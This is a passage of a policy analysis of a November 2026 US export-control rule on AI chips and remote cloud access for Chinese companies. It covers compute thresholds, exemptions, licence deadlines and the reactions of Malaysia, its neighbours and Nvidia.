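BIS also closed a common way around US controls. Foreign-made products are normally exempt from many of these controls if American parts make up only a small share of their value. The new control covers American chips even when they are inside foreign-made servers.

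Operators and sellers now have to investigate who owns and controls their customers, which can be hard to establish. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. In such an arrangement, the data centre's owner may deal only with the intermediary. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so using an intermediary does not remove the licence requirement, but it makes the real customer easier to hide.

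### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million TPP. In H100s and in Nvidia's newer GB300s, that is:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

Two hundred GB300s fit into three of Nvidia's standard racks and cost roughly $8 million, at about $40,000 a chip. The limit is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. Any contract to train a leading model would far exceed the limit.

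A customer who stays under the limit can still do useful work. Running at their full rated speed for 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s could repeat the training of GPT-3 in about five days. But they would need more than four years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights. 200 GB300s would take even longer, because TPP overstates the GB300's advantage in training.

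The threshold limits training more than it limits serving customers, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. A training run is hard to split between several small contracts because the sites would have to work closely together. Running a finished model is easier to divide. A Chinese company could rent 150 GB300s from each of several unrelated providers and send some of its users to each, although a system that shifted work between the sites might turn them into linked data centres.

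### The exemption for recommender systems

Chinese companies can still rent unlimited computing power abroad for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media use to choose which products or videos each user sees. BIS does not think these systems pose the same threat to national security. The exemption probably matters most to companies such as ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations.

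It is also hard to police, because a chip used to select videos can also train a language model. The operator would have to monitor the customer's work or take the customer's word for it. Customers usually do not want their cloud provider to see what they are computing, and BIS cannot see it directly. The two kinds of work place different demands on a data centre's network and memory, which might help an operator notice a change, but a large company could easily mix them.

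### The deadline for existing customers

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop providing it or "face future export restrictions".

An operator must have its licence by the deadline, not just have applied for one. If the new applications take as long as Nvidia's did for the H200, an operator could miss the deadline through no fault of its own. It would then have to drop its customer or risk losing access to new chips.

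The wording of the threat may reflect a legal difficulty. An operator that bought its chips lawfully and has rented them to the same customer ever since is not exporting anything now. BIS can still deny it more chips, a severe penalty for a cloud company that has to keep up with competitors. Morrison Foerster thinks several of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. If BIS tried to punish a company for a contract from 2024, the company could point to the bureau's own advice of 2009 and 2014.

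### Orders at chip plants

Chinese companies can also get American technology by having their own designs made abroad, as Huawei did at TSMC. A chip manufacturer cannot always tell what a design is for. BIS therefore requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres, unless they can show otherwise. Another BIS (2026) rule, from April, describes three ways to overcome this presumption. The first two depend on the designer, which can be on BIS's approved list or meet the criteria for an "authorised" designer. The third depends on an approved company doing the packaging and testing, the final stages of production.

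The November rule leaves fewer of these options to designers in places where AI chips need a licence, which now include the five new countries. A Singaporean company designing an advanced chip for cars or phones could face more checks at TSMC, even if it has no connection to AI or China. Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for a wide range of industries.

### The formal end of the Diffusion Rule

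In spring 2025 BIS planned to repeal only parts of the Diffusion Rule and issue a simpler framework. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final version to the White House for review in February 2026. This was apparently the draft that the Commerce Department withdrew in March.

The November rule finally removed the worldwide licence requirement and most of the other provisions. It also deleted the control on unpublished model weights, so American developers no longer have to consider whether a future administration might start enforcing it. No other US export control specifically covers the weights of advanced models.

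BIS kept two parts: the exception for companies that develop, manufacture or store chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The exception matters more now that chips going to Malaysia need a licence. BIS needs the worldwide reach to control a shipment from Taiwan to a data centre in Japan, because neither the chips nor the parties to the sale have to be American.

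### How the two rules differ

| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips need a licence | Everywhere, with broad exceptions for 18 partners | Countries covered since 2023, plus five more |
| Quantity | National allocations and company caps | No caps |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | Approval needed for large projects, up to 7% of the company's chips | No licence or limit, but monthly reports |
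| Japanese cloud company in Malaysia | Same as an American one | Licence |
| Large rentals to Chinese companies | Few restrictions | Licence |
| Unpublished model weights | Licence for the most powerful | No control |

The new rule does not sort all countries into tiers, so Poland, India and Israel can no longer complain about being in the second tier. Most buyers in those countries need no licence. But a government may feel more insulted to be one of five named for diversion than one of about 120 in a middle group. This may be especially true of Singapore, which had already brought prosecutions over server sales.

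BIS also stopped trying to keep the largest clusters in the United States and partner countries. An American company could now put half of its chips in Malaysia if it reported them and did not rent too many to Chinese customers. But the limit on remote access is stricter than anything in the Diffusion Rule.

The new rule sets no caps, but local companies will not necessarily get more chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian company could expect a licence as long as its country had some of its allocation left. Under the new rule there is no allocation to check, so licences depend on how BIS decides individual applications. A slow or cautious review can restrict supply as effectively as a quota.

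### Nvidia's halt and the effect on investment

On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), partners such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The Financial Times could not establish whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply. It did not list Brazil among the countries affected.

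The rule did not require a complete halt, since it exempts American buyers and allows a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way. But Nvidia had good reasons to be careful. Congress was investigating its sales, and BIS had just put its former customer Megaspeed on the Entity List. A seller that misjudges who will use its chips can be liable, so it may prefer to ship nothing until it has checked every customer.

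Malaysia had the most to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Some of those projects relied on expected demand from Chinese AI companies. On 17 November, shares of MN Holdings, a Malaysian company exposed to the industry, fell by as much as 19% during the day (EconoTimes, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*, 2026).

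Some of the damage came before the rule. On 13 November, Teoh (2026) cited banking executives who said financing had stalled for about half of the planned Malaysian data centres (*Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Lenders were reacting to both the smuggling investigations and the possibility of new controls, so the rule's effect is hard to separate from that of the Megaspeed scandal.

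The Chinese demand also complicates the vacuum argument, which assumes that a country refused American chips will still want to build data centres. Chinese companies rented in Malaysia largely because they could get Nvidia chips there. If they no longer can, some of the planned data centres will have no customers. Filling them with Huawei's Ascend chips would not bring those customers back, since a company like Alibaba can use Ascend chips at home. Malaysia's own needs, such as its government computing project, would remain, but they are much smaller.

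### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's first response was to comply. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the government said on 18 November that data centres would have to follow the American rules. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify the owners of 117 approved data centre projects once he officially received the requirements. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that Malaysia was investigating alleged re-exports. After BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, the government urged data centre operators to cut ties with them (Goh, *US AI chip blacklist*, 2026).

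On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia did not have proper records of who was importing Nvidia's chips, and that he had asked the United States for the importers' names (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). The permit Malaysia introduced in 2025 applies to chips that leave or pass through the country, which may be why officials know little about those that stay. BIS will receive much of the missing information from exporters. Unless it shares that information, it will be threatening to penalise governments for evasion they cannot detect.

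In an interview published on 24 November, Anwar accepted that the United States could forbid its own companies to export to China and said that Malaysia would watch whether they did. But the American rules would not stop Malaysia from working with Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026). He also wanted foreign investors to pay for any help they needed to protect their supply chains.

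A week later Anwar told parliament that he would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but not a similar limit on Chinese or other companies. The rule's main provisions include no such condition, so he may have been describing wider trade talks with Washington. He did not expect the condition to cause trouble and said, according to The Straits Times, that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its chip and electronics industries. His remarks concerned American investment in factories rather than purchases of AI chips, but Malaysia's dependence on that investment gives Washington influence that Huawei cannot easily offset.

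By 6 December Anwar had shifted his emphasis to jobs. He thought the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers, and he told two ministers to ask chipmakers about the impact. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that negotiations with Washington were continuing. The exception for manufacturers should protect many factory jobs, since the rule targets the use of chips in data centres. Jobs building and running data centres are more exposed.

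### Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Singapore's government said it was reviewing the rule (EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026)). Anwar raised the matter with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and said the two countries had begun to discuss a joint approach. He also hoped to speak to Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, because he thought a common position among South-east Asian countries would strengthen their case.

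Such a position may be hard to reach. Vietnam has needed licences since 2023, while the Philippines is not on the new list and could attract some of the investment that Malaysia loses. Washington can also offer each country separate terms, as it did in the Gulf.

Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil reacted much more quietly. Brazil may become the clearest test of whether buyers turn to Chinese suppliers. If Huawei goes ahead with its plan to offer Ascend chips through its Latin American cloud, a Brazilian company could rent them instead of waiting for a licence.

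None of the five governments is known to have ordered Chinese chips because of the rule. Malaysia's plan for a system built with Huawei predates it. But three weeks is far too short to show whether the rule will lead to such orders. A large data centre takes many months to plan, and buyers with unfilled Nvidia orders have reason to wait and see whether they can get a licence.

### The case for the rule

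John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he describes the most advanced American chips as "simply not for sale" to China. This is true of Nvidia's best models, but BIS had approved the sale of almost 880,000 slightly older chips to Chinese buyers by May. The government was therefore restricting rentals in Malaysia more tightly while permitting large sales to China itself.

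BIS has a better argument when it says that the control logically extends the existing ones. The earlier rules required a licence when a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia bought a chip but not when it rented the same chip from another company there, which made little sense.

The controls on renting chips are still looser than those on buying them. BIS reviews large rentals case by case, but applies a presumption of denial when a Chinese subsidiary abroad wants to buy chips. The difference has some logic, because an operator can cut off a renter who breaks the rules. But case-by-case review also leaves officials free to approve most rentals, and if they do, the rule's main effect would be to collect information.

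The restriction might temporarily reduce Huawei's exports, because Chinese companies that lose access to rented Nvidia chips will want more of Huawei's scarce Ascend chips at home. But the extra revenue could help Huawei later, and some of those companies would buy from smugglers instead.

The new control applies to exports and to transfers in other countries, so it does not seem to apply to data centres in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore also move its work from Johor to Virginia, where US authorities could at least inspect the site and order the operator to stop.

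### The choice of countries

The evidence for adding Malaysia and Singapore is strong, because the largest known cases of suspected diversion passed through South-east Asia. But none of the seven companies that BIS listed on 23 November is in Indonesia or Brazil. BIS may have unpublished intelligence about those two countries, or it may have expected smugglers to move there next.

The Commerce Secretary's power to add countries quickly should help when smugglers move to new countries, but BIS would still learn about a new route only after some chips had gone through it. The control on remote access avoids this problem for rentals because it applies in every country outside the United States.

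### The advantage for American companies

Microsoft and Google can send any number of chips to their own data centres in Malaysia, while YTL has to apply for a licence and wait. Only the American companies can promise computing power to a customer who needs it next spring. Over time, local companies may end up supplying land and electricity to American tenants.

The security reason for the distinction is that US authorities can more easily investigate and punish companies headquartered in the United States. But the same reasoning would apply almost as well to Japanese or German companies. The Diffusion Rule treated companies from 18 partner countries much like American ones, but the new rule does not.

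The exemption limits the damage to American influence, since most of the large cloud companies are American and can keep building in the five countries. It does not help a government that wants data centres under its own control. Malaysia considered Huawei for such a project, and the local companies that would run these systems now need licences. The rule is therefore strictest for the buyers who already had a reason to consider Chinese chips.

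### Can BIS process the licences?

BIS now has to handle applications for the five countries, applications for large rentals by Chinese customers anywhere abroad, and monthly reports on American shipments. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects. BIS already had few resources for its existing work. Officials short of time could defeat the purpose of the rule by approving applications without much checking, as they seem to have done with some of the H200 licences for China. If they let applications pile up instead, buyers would have a reason to look for another supplier.

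Companies also had only three days to prepare. The Commerce Department released the text on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November, with public comments to follow. The Diffusion Rule, which the industry had condemned as rushed, gave companies 120 days to comply. Short notice makes it harder for smugglers to stock up before the deadline, but in this case it probably contributed to Nvidia's decision to stop shipping to everyone.

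### Bills in Congress

BIS can change or withdraw the rule without asking Congress. A law would last longer and could settle the doubts about the bureau's authority over services that involve no export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls explicitly to remote access. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that members of Congress were pushing in November to include several export control measures in the annual defence bill. A company planning a data centre in Johor therefore has to allow for further restrictions and for the chance that BIS will soften the rule after reading the comments.
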